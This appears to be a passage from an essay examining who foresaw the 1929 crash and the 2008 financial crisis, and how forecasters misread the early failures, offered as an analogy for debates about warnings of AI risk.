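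Those new seats could also explain the low price. In February 1929 the exchange gave each member the right to a quarter of a new seat, which members could sell. This would raise the number of seats from 1,100 to 1,375, so more brokers would compete for the same customers. White doubts this explanation. Trading was heavier in every month of 1929 than a year earlier, and the difference between buying and selling prices, from which brokers earned money, hardly narrowed. Brokers also seemed to recover their confidence just after the crash. On the New York Curb Exchange, a smaller market, seats had likewise sold for less than his model predicted since early 1929.

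The predicted price is less reliable than it looks, however, because White's model explains only about 5 percent of the month-to-month variation in the returns on seats from 1920 to 1927. Errors in the model could account for much of the 15 percent shortfall in July 1929.

White's other evidence about brokers is suggestive at best. Newspapers reported that some buyers of seats were young and inexperienced, including a 22-year-old telephone clerk whose employer gave him a seat as a reward. White takes this as a sign that older members were happy to leave. J. P. Morgan sold his quarter-seat on 26 September and John D. Rockefeller sold his on 3 October, but neither left any hint of whether he foresaw the crash or was lucky.

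Even an investor who followed seat prices closely would have learned little from them. Seat prices rose from June until the beginning of October, and were low only compared with White's prediction. White also found that seat prices had not helped to predict share prices between 1920 and mid-1928. The interest gap on call loans did better in the same test, since shares tended to do worse after months when the gap was wide. In 1929 the new seats made the signal even harder to read, because anyone who noticed that seats were cheap could attribute this to the increase in their number. In terms of the four stages, the brokers' doubts were hardly available to the public as a signal.

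### What the public paid for investment trusts

Buyers of investment trusts were much more optimistic. These trusts were closed-end funds, companies that owned shares in other companies and whose own shares traded on the market. Economists can rarely compare a share's price with a known value, but they can for these funds because the holdings have market prices of their own. De Long and Shleifer (1991), in *The Stock Market Bubble of 1929*, found that the median established fund sold for 37 percent more than its holdings were worth in the first quarter of 1929. The premium rose to 47 percent in the third quarter, but by December the median fund sold for 8 percent less than its holdings were worth.

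At the summer premium, an investor in a fund paid $147 for shares that cost $100 on the open market. He could not easily buy the same shares himself, because most funds kept their holdings secret until after the crash. Many people also believed that a good manager was worth the extra money. On 21 September *The Magazine of Wall Street* advised that a price 150 to 200 percent above the value of the holdings might be reasonable if the managers could earn 20 percent a year.

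Goldman Sachs set up one trust that invested in a second, which invested in a third. If shares in each trust had sold for 50 percent more than its holdings were worth, and the first two trusts had each put all their money into the next, a buyer of the first would have paid about $3.38 for each dollar of ordinary shares held by the third (1.5³ ≈ 3.38).

Some people warned against such prices. A financial adviser in Boston asked in large advertisements, "Are You Paying $800 for General Electric When You Buy Investment Trusts?"

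De Long and Shleifer inferred from the premiums that leading American shares as a whole were overpriced by at least 30 percent in late summer. Bierman objects that they had only nine observations for July 1929, five for August and two for September, the months that matter most. The July premiums ranged from 8 to 277 percent, with a median of 18 percent, so the result depends heavily on which funds happened to reveal their holdings. He adds that rational investors may pay for skilled management, as they have with Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway.

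New funds had no record of skilled management, yet in the summer of 1929 the median new fund sold for 25 percent more than the value of its holdings. This is good evidence that people who bought funds were too optimistic, but weaker evidence that other shares were overpriced, because those may have had different buyers.

### Who took precautions

Brokers' clearest precaution was to demand larger cash deposits from their customers. In the mid-1920s a customer typically put down 20 to 25 percent of the price of a share. During the boom brokers raised this to 40 or 50 percent, and to as much as 75 percent on some shares. The 10 percent deposits often mentioned in accounts of 1929 were well below what was typical.

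The higher margins are also a partial answer to Liu and colleagues, since lenders with a larger cushion needed to charge less extra interest. Immediately after the crash, J. P. Morgan's firm cut its margin requirement from 40 to 25 percent because it believed lower share prices had reduced the risk.

These precautions protected the brokers well. Rappoport and White report that only 0.16 percent of the stock exchange's members failed in 1929, compared with an average of 0.27 percent a year from 1922 to 1928. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also helped by lending freely to banks during the crash, which let them support the brokers.

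For customers, the same precautions made the crash worse. Suppose an investor had shares worth $200 and owed his broker $100. If the broker required the investor's own stake to be at least 25 percent of the shares' value, he would demand more cash once the shares fell to $133, a drop of a third. If the broker raised the requirement to 40 percent, he would demand cash at $167, a drop of a sixth. When a customer could not pay, the broker sold the shares, which pushed prices down and led brokers to demand cash from other customers.

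Borowiecki and colleagues calculated how close the market was to the point at which forced sales would keep causing more forced sales. They conclude that the tightening of margins in the first nine months of 1929, together with modest price falls in September and early October, made the market unstable. Between mid-September and mid-November, the Dow fell by an average of 2.8 percent on days when *The Wall Street Journal* reported forced sales and rose by an average of 0.5 percent on other days. Falling prices also cause forced sales, but brokers often sent out margin calls overnight and the selling followed the next morning.

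Brokers and their lenders therefore believed in the danger enough to protect themselves, but they kept lending. Brokers' loans almost doubled, from $4.4 billion at the start of 1928 to $8.5 billion on 1 October 1929. Lenders were earning extra interest, and they could expect brokers to sell a customer's shares before the loan was at risk. The customers had no such protection and had heard the public warnings since February, but in August and September they bought about $1 billion of shares in new investment trusts.

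## Who saw the danger in housing and credit before 2008

Brokers in 1929 protected themselves by demanding larger deposits, and very few of them failed. Before 2008, the banks closest to the mortgage market kept much of the mortgage risk themselves. Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch had lost $118 billion on it by June 2008, according to figures in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012). Yet in 2005 and 2006, analysts at several banks had calculated quite accurately how much investors would lose if house prices fell.

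### How risky loans became highly rated bonds

By one measure, subprime mortgages, which carried higher interest, made up about a quarter of new American home loans in 2005 and 2006 (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, 2009). The lender usually sold the loan to an investment bank. The bank pooled it with a couple of thousand others and sold bonds that paid investors from the borrowers' monthly payments.

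Each pool had several ranks of bonds. The lowest took losses first, and the highest, which rating agencies graded AAA, took them last. If the lower-ranked bonds made up 20 percent of a pool, and lenders recovered half of each loan after seizing the house, 40 percent of the borrowers could lose their homes before AAA investors lost anything (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

Banks then gathered 90 or 100 of the lower-ranked bonds, mostly graded BBB, from different pools and issued a second set of ranked bonds against them. They called these collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, and the agencies graded the top CDO bonds AAA as well. Insurers and banks also sold protection against losses through contracts called credit default swaps. *The Origins of the Financial Crisis*, from the Brookings Institution, points out that the sellers put up very little capital to back these promises.

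Pooling mortgages protects investors when borrowers get into trouble one at a time, through illness or divorce. It helps much less when house prices fall across the country, because many borrowers then simultaneously owe more than their homes are worth.

### Warnings from economists and officials

Edward Gramlich, a governor of the Federal Reserve from 1997 to 2005, worried about the loans themselves. Around 2000 he privately suggested to the chairman, Alan Greenspan, that the Fed send examiners into the consumer-lending companies that banks owned. Greenspan opposed this because he thought checking so many lenders would take a huge effort and might reduce the supply of subprime credit. Gramlich did not take the idea to the full board. The Wall Street Journal reported the exchange in June 2007, so the account relies on what both men remembered after subprime lenders had begun to fail. Gramlich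 was milder in public. In a May 2004 speech he described abusive lending and high foreclosure rates, but judged that subprime lending had probably done more good than harm. He wanted to protect borrowers, and did not predict that their losses would bring down banks.

In September 2004 Chris Swecker, who ran the FBI's criminal division, told reporters that mortgage fraud could become an "epidemic". He hoped to prevent a problem as large as the savings and loan crisis, in which about a thousand American lenders had failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. The press reported the warning, but the FBI had moved many of its financial investigators to counterterrorism after September 2001, and fraud kept growing. Banks filed about twenty times as many reports of suspected mortgage fraud in 2005 as in 1996. Some of this fraud made borrowers more likely to default if house prices fell. The economist Austan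 Goolsbee noted in 2008 that lenders had let buyers lie about whether they would live in the homes they were buying, and people abandon a second home more readily than the one they live in.

In 2003 the Yale economist Robert Shiller and Karl Case found signs of a housing bubble in some cities but thought a nationwide fall in prices unlikely. By 2005 Shiller was more worried. The second edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance* showed that American house prices had risen by less than 1 percent a year, after inflation, between 1890 and 2004. He warned that a large fall could bankrupt many households and then financial institutions, and might cause a worldwide recession.

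The book got plenty of attention because Shiller was famous for warning about technology shares in 2000. But other economists disagreed with him, including two at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who had argued in 2004 that low interest rates and rising incomes could explain house prices. Shiller had served on an advisory panel at the New York Fed until 2004, and he admitted in a 2008 newspaper column that he had warned about bubbles there only "very gently", because he was afraid that the group would shun him if he strayed too far from its consensus. Yudkowsky's account of the smoke-filled room predicts this kind of restraint, although Shiller described it only after he had turned out to be right.

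Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves the world's central banks, looked at the financial system as a whole. In August 2003, at the annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, they argued that low inflation did not guarantee financial stability, because credit and asset prices could grow too fast for years while consumer prices rose slowly. They thought central banks should sometimes raise interest rates to restrain such a boom.

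Greenspan argued that a central bank could not reliably recognize a bubble and should instead repair the damage afterwards. The Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming* reports that policymakers gave a similar reason for leaving debts and balance sheets out of their models, saying that bubbles are hard to identify and that nobody can reliably predict their effects. In June 2007 the Bank for International Settlements reminded readers that almost nobody had foreseen the Great Depression. Its economists never said when a crisis would come, and the value of a warning like theirs depends on how often credit booms end in crisis.

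At the same meeting in August 2005, held to celebrate Greenspan's career, Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), came closest to describing how the crisis would work. His paper, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, argued that fund managers and bankers earned bonuses in good years and lost little in bad ones, so they had reason to take risks, such as selling credit default swaps, that paid a steady income but very occasionally caused enormous losses. Rajan warned that if banks suffered losses and nobody knew which had lost most, they might stop lending to each other, and a full financial crisis could follow.

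Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, called the basic premise of Rajan's paper "largely misguided". He compared finance to transport, where aircraft and trains have made travel far better even though a single accident can now kill many people. Rajan later wrote that he had felt like an early Christian among half-starved lions. He thought a catastrophic meltdown had become more likely but was still improbable. He and his critics therefore differed mainly over whether a small chance of one justified changing how financiers were paid.

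Summers himself described the same kind of risk three years later, in a discussion of the paper by Gerardi and colleagues. He spoke of a long tradition of financial messes made by people who sold cheap insurance against unlikely events, profited for years, and kept selling it until one of those events happened.

Many other economists were worried about a different crisis. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* describes how sharply analysts focused on the "China problem". The United States was importing much more than it exported and China was lending it the difference, so economists feared that foreigners would sell their dollars. They focused on China partly because its state-controlled economy fitted the economic models of the mid-twentieth century, while the balance sheets of American and European banks did not. People who feared a dollar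 crash had noticed a real weakness but prepared for the wrong event, because in the autumn of 2008 investors rushed to buy dollars.

### What the banks' analysts calculated

Lenders and investors could have gone wrong in two ways. They might have thought that borrowers would keep paying even if house prices fell, or they might have thought that prices would not fall. Gerardi and colleagues separate the two with a simple equation:

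df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt)

Here f stands for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time. The change in foreclosures over time depends on how strongly they respond to prices (df/dp) and on how prices change (dp/dt).

"Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis" examines what a careful analyst could have learned from data up to the end of 2004. The paper fits a statistical model to Massachusetts property records from 2000 to 2004, when prices in the state were rising by more than 10 percent a year. Given the actual house prices of the following years, the model accounted for about 85 percent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 percent among those who had bought in 2005. Nicholas Souleles, who commented on the paper, objected that an analyst in 2005 could not have known which type of equation would work well outside the range of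 the data. An analyst who wanted a reassuring answer could also have chosen a model that gave one.

Gerardi and colleagues then read what analysts at five large banks had written in 2004, 2005 and 2006. The most revealing document is a Lehman Brothers report dated 15 August 2005, three years before the bank failed. In it, analysts estimated the losses on a typical pool of new subprime loans under five assumptions about house prices, and gave each assumption a probability.

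| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | No change for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

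The meltdown happened, and prices fell somewhat further than the scenario assumed. By 2012 analysts expected such pools to lose about 22 percent, which fits the pattern in the table. If lenders recovered half of each failed loan, a loss of 17.1 percent meant about a third of the borrowers would lose their homes (0.171/0.5 ≈ 0.34). According to the report, a meltdown would also cause massive losses on all but the highest-ranked bonds. Anyone who read it in 2005 could have learned most of what there was to know about what would happen if house prices fell.

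The probabilities that Lehman's analysts assigned made those consequences look unimportant. Weighting each loss by its probability gives an average loss of 6.0 percent, hardly more than the base case. If they had given the meltdown a 40 percent chance instead of 5 percent, and reduced the other probabilities in proportion, the average would have been about 10 percent.

Analysts at other banks reached similar results. In April 2006, a JPMorgan report compared cities. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88 percent since the loans were made, 2 percent of subprime borrowers were behind on their payments. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by 6 percent, 20 percent were behind. Extending this pattern to a 20 percent fall in prices would have predicted 35 percent of borrowers falling behind, and the actual figure for one large group of loans was 39 percent. Another bank's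 analysts warned in October 2005 that rating agencies might downgrade highly rated bonds even if they never defaulted. Investors who had to value their holdings at market prices could then suffer disastrous losses.

In September 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's considered a scenario in which house prices fell by 30 percent on the coasts and 10 percent inland within two years. It predicted losses of only 5.8 percent and no damage to any bond with a good rating. Analysts at one bank publicly disagreed and estimated losses more than twice as high for the same scenario, but they remained optimistic about subprime bonds because they thought the scenario was so unlikely.

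Most of these analysts expected house prices to keep rising, but more slowly. One report called the risk of a national fall "remote", because average American house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank replied that prices had often fallen after adjusting for inflation, but such doubts were rare. In every update from December 2006 to March 2007, JPMorgan's analysts saw signs that prices were stabilizing. In September 2007 they said that the market was near the bottom, but the title of their next update, in November, began with "UGLY!"

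A 5 percent estimate was not necessarily foolish just because the event happened, since one in twenty such events should happen. But Lehman's analysts also gave an 80 percent chance that house prices would grow by at least 5 percent a year, and Foote and colleagues find nothing in the long-run record to justify that. The analysts noticed the danger of falling prices but discounted it because they did not believe that prices would fall.

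The economist Deborah Lucas doubted that the reports showed what anyone believed. Banks use research reports to sell securities, so an analyst who called a crash likely would have discouraged customers from buying. After the crisis, banks also had a legal reason to call it unforeseeable, because customers could sue a bank that had knowingly sold them bad investments. Lucas thought many investors must have recognized that large losses were possible. Lending to risky companies had grown quickly by 2004, yet the extra interest lenders charged had fallen to less than half its historical average. She concluded that investors had deliberately accepted the risk.

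### Two teams in the same bank

A 5 percent chance of a meltdown was too high to justify the CDOs' AAA ratings. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB bonds, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, and its AAA investors lose money only if more than 30 fail. If the failures are independent, about five bonds will fail, and the chance of more than 30 failing is far below one in a billion. But if all 100 would fail together in a national fall in house prices, the AAA investors have a 5 percent chance of losing money. By comparison, only 0.07 percent of the AAA mortgage bonds that Standard & Poor's rated between 1978 and 2004 had defaulted by the end of that period.

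The information needed for this calculation was already available. Analysts who studied ordinary mortgage bonds modelled individual borrowers, so they could work out what a fall in house prices would do. CDO analysts worked in a separate group and looked instead at how closely the prices of insurance on different BBB bonds had moved together in the past. House prices had been rising everywhere and the bonds had seldom got into trouble at the same time, and the CDO analysts assumed that this would continue.

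Investors lost money on fewer than 10 percent of the AAA bonds that banks issued directly against mortgages in 2006, but on about 90 percent of the AAA bonds from that year's CDOs.

In September 2005 the mortgage team at UBS gave a presentation subtitled "Its (Almost) All About Home Prices", and during the boom it published reports showing that even a small fall in home prices would wipe out the BBB bonds. At the same time, UBS was creating CDOs out of such bonds and keeping many of them. By June 2008 it had lost $38 billion. Foote and colleagues suggest that employees who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up, or that nobody listened when they did. In either case, the people who noticed the danger did not make the investment decisions.

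### How insiders invested their own money

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". If so, people who packaged mortgages for a living should have been careful with their own homes, whatever they told customers. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether they were.

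The researchers took names from the list of people who attended the industry's main conference in Las Vegas in early 2006, and used public records to trace the homes that 400 of them had bought and sold. Most were middle-ranking managers at banks, mortgage lenders and investment firms. They were compared with 400 financial analysts who covered large companies outside house-building, and with 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property. The analysts were a useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and also earned large bonuses in the boom, but had no special knowledge of mortgages.

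Mortgage staff who expected a crash should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. In 2005 they sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without buying replacements, compared with 4.4 for financial analysts and 6.0 for lawyers. That year they also bought 12.1 second homes or more expensive replacements per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers, though chance could explain the difference from the lawyers. The gap between mortgage staff and financial analysts was wider in southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York.

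Because of their timing, the mortgage staff also earned less on their housing investments than the financial analysts. Their return from 2000 to the end of 2010 was about 4.5 percentage points lower, after adjustment for age. Staff who sold mortgage securities did worse than those who bought them, which is evidence against the idea that the sellers knew they were passing on bad investments. The mortgage staff sold slightly more homes than the others from 2007 to 2009, but the difference came mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

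Higher pay does not fully explain the purchases. Average income among the mortgage staff who bought homes rose from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. If they had expected the good years to end soon, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. Instead, the average price rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times income.

This is strong evidence that the typical insider did not expect a national fall in house prices, but weaker evidence about what insiders expected from subprime loans. A manager could think that borrowers in poor neighbourhoods would default and still feel safe buying a beach house. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether anyone had also bet against housing on the stock market, though such bets were expensive and tracked house prices poorly. A few people could also have known better without changing the average much, and the study did not cover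 chief executives.

Executives at Bear Stearns made a similar mistake. They were major investors in two of the bank's own funds, which reported enormous losses on subprime securities in June 2007. Rajan had proposed that managers keep part of their pay in the funds they ran, so that they would share the losses. That discourages managers from ignoring a risk they see because others will bear the losses, but it could do little to restrain managers who did not believe the risk existed.

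Some investors did not share the losses in this way. Calomiris (2008) argued that a conflict of interest between asset managers and their clients best explained investors' unwise purchases of subprime securities. A manager with an annual bonus could accept the 5 percent chance of a meltdown that Lehman estimated, since he would probably collect several bonuses before it came and would not have to return them. Lucas's explanation and the housing study are therefore compatible. Many people in the industry thought a crash very unlikely, and their pay gave them little reason to check.

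The people who profited most came from outside the mortgage business. John Paulson, who ran a hedge fund that specialized in company mergers, made $15 billion in 2007 by buying insurance on subprime bonds. His team had charted house prices since 1975 and concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40 percent to return to their trend. Shiller had published much the same evidence. Michael Burry, a former doctor, made almost $1 billion for his fund after reading the prospectuses of individual mortgage pools. When Paulson tried to raise money for his bet, one potential investor was put off because the best-known mortgage specialists were far more optimistic.

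### Counting the people who were right

Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, wanted to know whether anyone had foreseen the whole crisis, including the recession. Bezemer (2009) took the title *No One Saw This Coming* from a common excuse and set out to refute it. He counted a prediction only if it met four conditions:

- The forecaster explained how he or she had reached it.
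- It went beyond a fall in property prices and explained how that fall would cause a recession.
- The forecaster had made it personally and in public before the event.
- It said something about when the crisis would happen.

Twelve people qualified, including Shiller, Nouriel Roubini of New York University and Wynne Godley of the Levy Economics Institute. The institute predicted in April 2007 that American growth would slow "almost to zero sometime between now and 2008". Gramlich would not qualify because he did not predict a recession, and Rajan would not because he gave no date.

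But someone is always predicting a recession. Suppose 400 economists and commentators publish forecasts regularly, and in any period 3 percent of them happen to predict a recession caused by property and debt. If one occurs, twelve of them will seem to have foreseen it, even if none has any skill. Bezemer's conditions exclude vague forecasts and claims made after the event, but not people who had made the same prediction many times before. Godley, for example, had been warning since 1999 that Americans could not keep borrowing at the same rate. The conditions also give no count of people who used similar reasoning and were wrong.

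Bezemer's best argument against luck is that the successful forecasters had a method in common, which luck alone would give no particular reason to expect. Several of them used accounting models, which track who owes money to whom and so show when households can keep spending only by borrowing more. The equilibrium models that central banks and most academic economists used largely left out such debts.

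Bezemer identified the accounting models as a shared method only after he had picked forecasters who had been right, which weakens the evidence for the models. Some of the twelve also reasoned quite differently, such as Fred Harrison, a British writer who relied on a supposed 18-year cycle in land prices. To show that the models could tell a dangerous boom from a harmless one, somebody would have to collect the forecasts of everyone who used them, including in years without a crisis. Bezemer's list shows that some people saw the crisis coming, but it gives little help in deciding which of hundreds of forecasters a policymaker in 2005 should have believed.

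### The official verdicts

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, six members chosen by Democrats, concluded in January 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable. They wrote that there had been warning signs but that these "were ignored or discounted." They blamed reckless bankers and weak regulators, above all the Federal Reserve, which could set rules for all mortgage lenders but did not use that power broadly until 2008.

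The majority was right that there were plenty of warnings, but its phrase covers people who needed different kinds of help. Greenspan knew of Gramlich's concern and chose not to act. The Lehman analysts had calculated the losses but did not believe the scenario would happen. Most of the mortgage staff in Las Vegas seem to have seen no danger to the housing market. Stricter rules might have stopped many bad loans in any of these cases, but further warnings would probably not have changed what the Lehman analysts believed, because they already had the relevant numbers.

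All four Republican appointees to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission dissented from its report. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought the majority put too much weight on American regulation. Several European countries with different rules had also had housing bubbles and bank failures, so the three looked for causes those countries shared with the United States, such as a worldwide surplus of cheap credit. On their account, an American regulator who had acted on every domestic warning might still have faced a crisis.

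Peter Wallison, the fourth, blamed the government's efforts to increase home ownership. He counted 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages by 2008, about half of all mortgages in the country, and argued that hardly anyone in the market had known the number. If he was right, a crucial part of the evidence was not available. Foote and colleagues reject his explanation of the boom because the government had supported home loans with no deposit on a huge scale since the 1940s without causing such a crisis, and because the share of Massachusetts buyers who paid no deposit fell after a federal campaign for home ownership began in 1994. They also write that the market had plenty of data on individual loans, though the data covered subprime securities better than the other loans Wallison counted.

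The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office investigated why the Fund had given so little warning. Its report, also from early 2011, covered 2004 to 2007 and found that the Fund had mostly been optimistic. In April 2007 the IMF still wrote in its main forecast that risks to the world economy had declined over the previous six months. The evaluators blamed groupthink, a shared assumption that large rich countries would not have a major financial crisis, and poor cooperation between the economists who studied whole economies and those who studied banks. Rajan was the Fund's chief economist when he spoke at Jackson Hole, but his colleagues did not include his argument in their regular assessments of member countries.

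Incentives inside the IMF made this worse. Staff told the evaluators that strong dissent could damage a career, and that nobody suffered for being wrong along with everyone else. They said this after the crisis, when economists who had missed it had good reason to blame pressure from their superiors. Shiller's similar story about the New York Fed makes the staff's statements more believable, though he also told it afterwards.

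Sceptics about AI warnings would expect to find people who were more alarmed in private than in public. The IMF staff and Shiller partly fit that description, but managers in the mortgage industry do not. They bought more second homes than financial analysts did, and they had no need to impress colleagues when making that choice.

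## How the first failures were read in 1929–31 and 2007–08

The warnings described so far came before anything had visibly broken. People who count on AI warning shots are relying on how people respond after a visible failure. After October 1929, and again during 2007, people noticed the failure at once, and many acted within days. But most of them mistook it for a smaller, more familiar kind of trouble, and they took more than a year to give up that belief.

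### Harvard and Yale after the crash

The Harvard Economic Service sold forecasts to businesses for $100 a year. It followed three curves, for speculation (largely share prices), business (bank payments and commodity prices) and money (interest rates). A fall in the speculation curve was supposed to come six to twelve months before a fall in business. The staff had found this pattern by searching figures from 1904 to 1913, so its good fit in those years did not prove that it would hold later.

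*Forecasting the Depression* (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986) traces what the service told its subscribers. On 20 April 1929 it warned of "some recession from the present level of business" and perhaps a long fall in share prices, but it did not think business was strained enough for a real depression. On 18 May it wrote that the signs of recession "continue to pile up". This was a good forecast, since the American economy began to shrink that August.

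The service became less gloomy as share prices rose. On 21 September it listed weak construction and poor harvests but noted that general business had not declined sharply. On 19 October, days before the crash, it had little doubt that the Federal Reserve would make borrowing easier if a recession threatened serious harm.

On 2 November the service accepted that losses on shares would make the recession worse. But it took the quick drop in interest rates as evidence that business was sound, and concluded that the recession was "not the precursor of business depression". In December it forecast a recovery by spring. In August 1930 it still expected a recovery, and in June 1931 it announced that the first improvement was under way. It did not admit until December 1931 that it could see no adequate grounds for predicting a revival. By then industrial production was about 40 percent lower than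 in the summer of 1929.

Irving Fisher, who ran a competing service at Yale, had seen none of the danger signs that worried Harvard in the spring, and he remained more optimistic. On 4 November 1929 he argued that industrial shares were too cheap at less than 11 times annual earnings. In May 1930 he compared the recession to a thunder-shower and the slump of 1920–21 to a tornado. In October 1931 he thought September might have been the low point, but production kept falling until the following July.

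Harvard also used the slump of 1920–21 as its guide. The comparison was comforting because that slump, though severe, had ended after 18 months. When the service repeated the comparison in June 1931, the new slump had already lasted 22 months.

### The forecast Harvard held back

The economist James Tobin used to tell a story he had heard as a student from W. L. Crum, one of the professors at the Harvard service. In the summer of 1929 a statistical assistant became alarmed because the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw nothing in business conditions to justify such a forecast. He also feared that gloomy news from an influential service could harm the markets, so he kept the forecast out of the published report.

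If the story is true, Crum kept a correct warning from subscribers, though they had already read in April and May about a coming recession. Fair and colleagues also checked whether the charts really looked so alarming. They fitted equations to the three Harvard curves and an index of industrial production, using only figures from before each forecast. In the version most favourable to the story, all three curves helped to predict one another. The table compares that version's forecasts with what happened.

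| Forecast starting in | Predicted change in industrial production over two years | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| July 1929 | −15% | −30% |
| October 1929 | +18% | −37% |
| November 1929 | +8% | −39% |

Only the July forecast supports Crum's story, and Fair and colleagues call that support mild. The forecast depended on a 10 percent fall in Harvard's speculation curve between March and June 1929. Two other share price indexes had no such fall, so it may have been a quirk of Harvard's figures. When the researchers used Harvard's own rule, that speculation leads business by six to twelve months, the July forecast showed no sign of a collapse.

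By October the equations predicted a boom, because share prices had risen again. The November forecast, which took in the first news of the crash, predicted that production would dip for a few months and then grow past its old level. Harvard told its subscribers much the same on 2 November. Fair and colleagues conclude that both services were justified in their optimism, even though they were wrong, because a modern statistician with the same data would have made the same mistake.

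The simplest of their equations helps to explain why. It predicts the logarithm of industrial production (IP) from its values in the previous two months:

log IP(t) = 0.037 + 1.399 log IP(t−1) − 0.413 log IP(t−2)

The last two coefficients add up to almost one (1.399 − 0.413 = 0.986), so after a fall in production, the equation predicts that production will stay near its new level. In September 1930, a re-estimated version forecast that the index would be 12.7 two years later, but the actual figure was 7.9.

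Fair and colleagues estimated these equations from data beginning in 1919 or later. That period had only one sharp slump before 1929, so nobody could learn from those figures alone what a long depression looks like. Their result is strong evidence that Harvard and Fisher did not overlook an obvious signal in their own charts. It is much weaker evidence about whether they missed signs outside the charts, such as the weakness of many American banks.

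More recent work suggests that a wider set of figures could have revealed the start of the downturn. *Could Diffusion Indexes Have Forecasted the Great Depression?* (Mathy and Zhao, 2025) uses a diffusion index, the share of economic series that are higher than a year earlier. The index, based on series such as steel output, car production and railway freight, peaked in May 1929. Someone following it could have recognized the peak by July, a month before the economy turned and three months before the crash.

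Mathy and Zhao acknowledge that nobody could have run exactly this test in 1929. They chose some of the series with hindsight, and other researchers constructed a few of them only after the slump. The index was also late in detecting the recession of 1920 and arguably gave a false signal in early 1924. Because it counts a 1 percent fall in a series the same as a 40 percent fall, it is better suited to detecting a recession than to measuring its depth. Harvard had already expected a recession in the spring, but it never foresaw a depression.

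### Freight cars for a recovery that did not come

From 1927 the Association of American Railroads published a quarterly national forecast of demand for freight cars. About six weeks before each quarter, regional boards asked companies how many cars they would need for coal, cement, grain and other goods. Forecasters who sell their opinions may have reasons to sound cheerful, but a company's traffic manager mainly needed the right number of cars. Klug, Landon-Lane and White (2002), in *How Could Everyone Have Been So Wrong?*, compared the companies' answers with the number of cars they used.

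For the spring quarter of 1930, the shippers forecast 8.2 million carloads and used 7.5 million. They overestimated by 9 percent (0.7/7.5), which was within the 3 to 10 percent range of their errors in the three years before the Depression. Two years later, even after almost three years of decline, they forecast 5.1 million and used 3.6 million, an overestimate of 42 percent (1.5/3.6).

The shippers guessed too high in all 17 quarters from the beginning of 1929 to early 1933. If they had been equally likely to guess too high or too low each time, the chance of such a run would have been about 1 in 131,000 (0.5¹⁷).

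Some firms may have asked for more freight cars than they expected to use, because running out was worse than having a few to spare. That would explain a small, steady overestimate, but not one that grew as the economy shrank. It also wouldn't explain why shippers underestimated their needs by as much as 15 percent in several quarters of 1933 and 1934, when business was recovering. The persistent overestimates were mainly for coal, timber, cement, bricks, automobiles and other industrial goods. Shippers of farm produce sometimes made large errors too, but in both directions, depending on the harvest.

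Klug and colleagues then tested whether a simple rule would have done better. The rule starts from the latest level of shipments (a), adds the recent trend (b) and multiplies the result by the usual seasonal pattern (c), taken from the same quarter of the previous year:

forecast(t) = [a(t−1) + b(t−1)] × c(t−4)

The rule's weights came from figures before the middle of 1927, so the slump did not influence them. The best setting put almost all the weight on the most recent quarter. Between 1927 and 1940 the rule's typical error was about 392,000 carloads, compared with 631,000 for the shippers' forecasts. A more sophisticated statistical model also beat the shippers by about a third. Traffic managers in 1930 did not have that model, but they knew about seasons and plotted trends, so they could have used something like the simple rule.

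For the first five or six quarters of the slump, the shippers did no worse than either method. The previous three recessions had lasted 18, 14 and 13 months, so a manager who expected an upturn in late 1930 was relying on his experience of the past decade. The shippers' mistake was to keep expecting an upturn after the slump had outlasted all three recessions, when those recessions were no longer a good guide to when it would end.

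This is compatible with Fair and colleagues' finding that better statistics would not have helped, because they were asking about the next two years and the shippers had to look only one quarter ahead. Forecasters using the simple rule would not have predicted the Depression either, but they would have stopped assuming that conditions were about to improve. People who could not have known in 1929 how bad the slump would become could still have noticed in 1931 that their reassuring forecasts kept failing, and become less confident in the next one.

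### Seeing the present and missing the future

The business press made the same mistake. *Expectations and forecasting during the Great Depression* (Mathy and Stekler, 2017) found that commentators described current conditions accurately but repeatedly announced that the economy had begun to recover. Mathy and Stekler explain their method in a companion paper, *Was the Deflation of the Depression Anticipated?* (2017). They scored statements from *The New York Times* and the *Commercial and Financial Chronicle* from +1 for a "vigorous recovery" to −2 for the worst downturn in American history, with separate scores for remarks about the present and the future.

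The scores for the present had a correlation of 0.91 with industrial production, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the forecasts had a correlation of only 0.17 with the Federal Reserve's later descriptions of the economy. Mathy and Stekler assigned the scores by hand, knowing how events had turned out, but this is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

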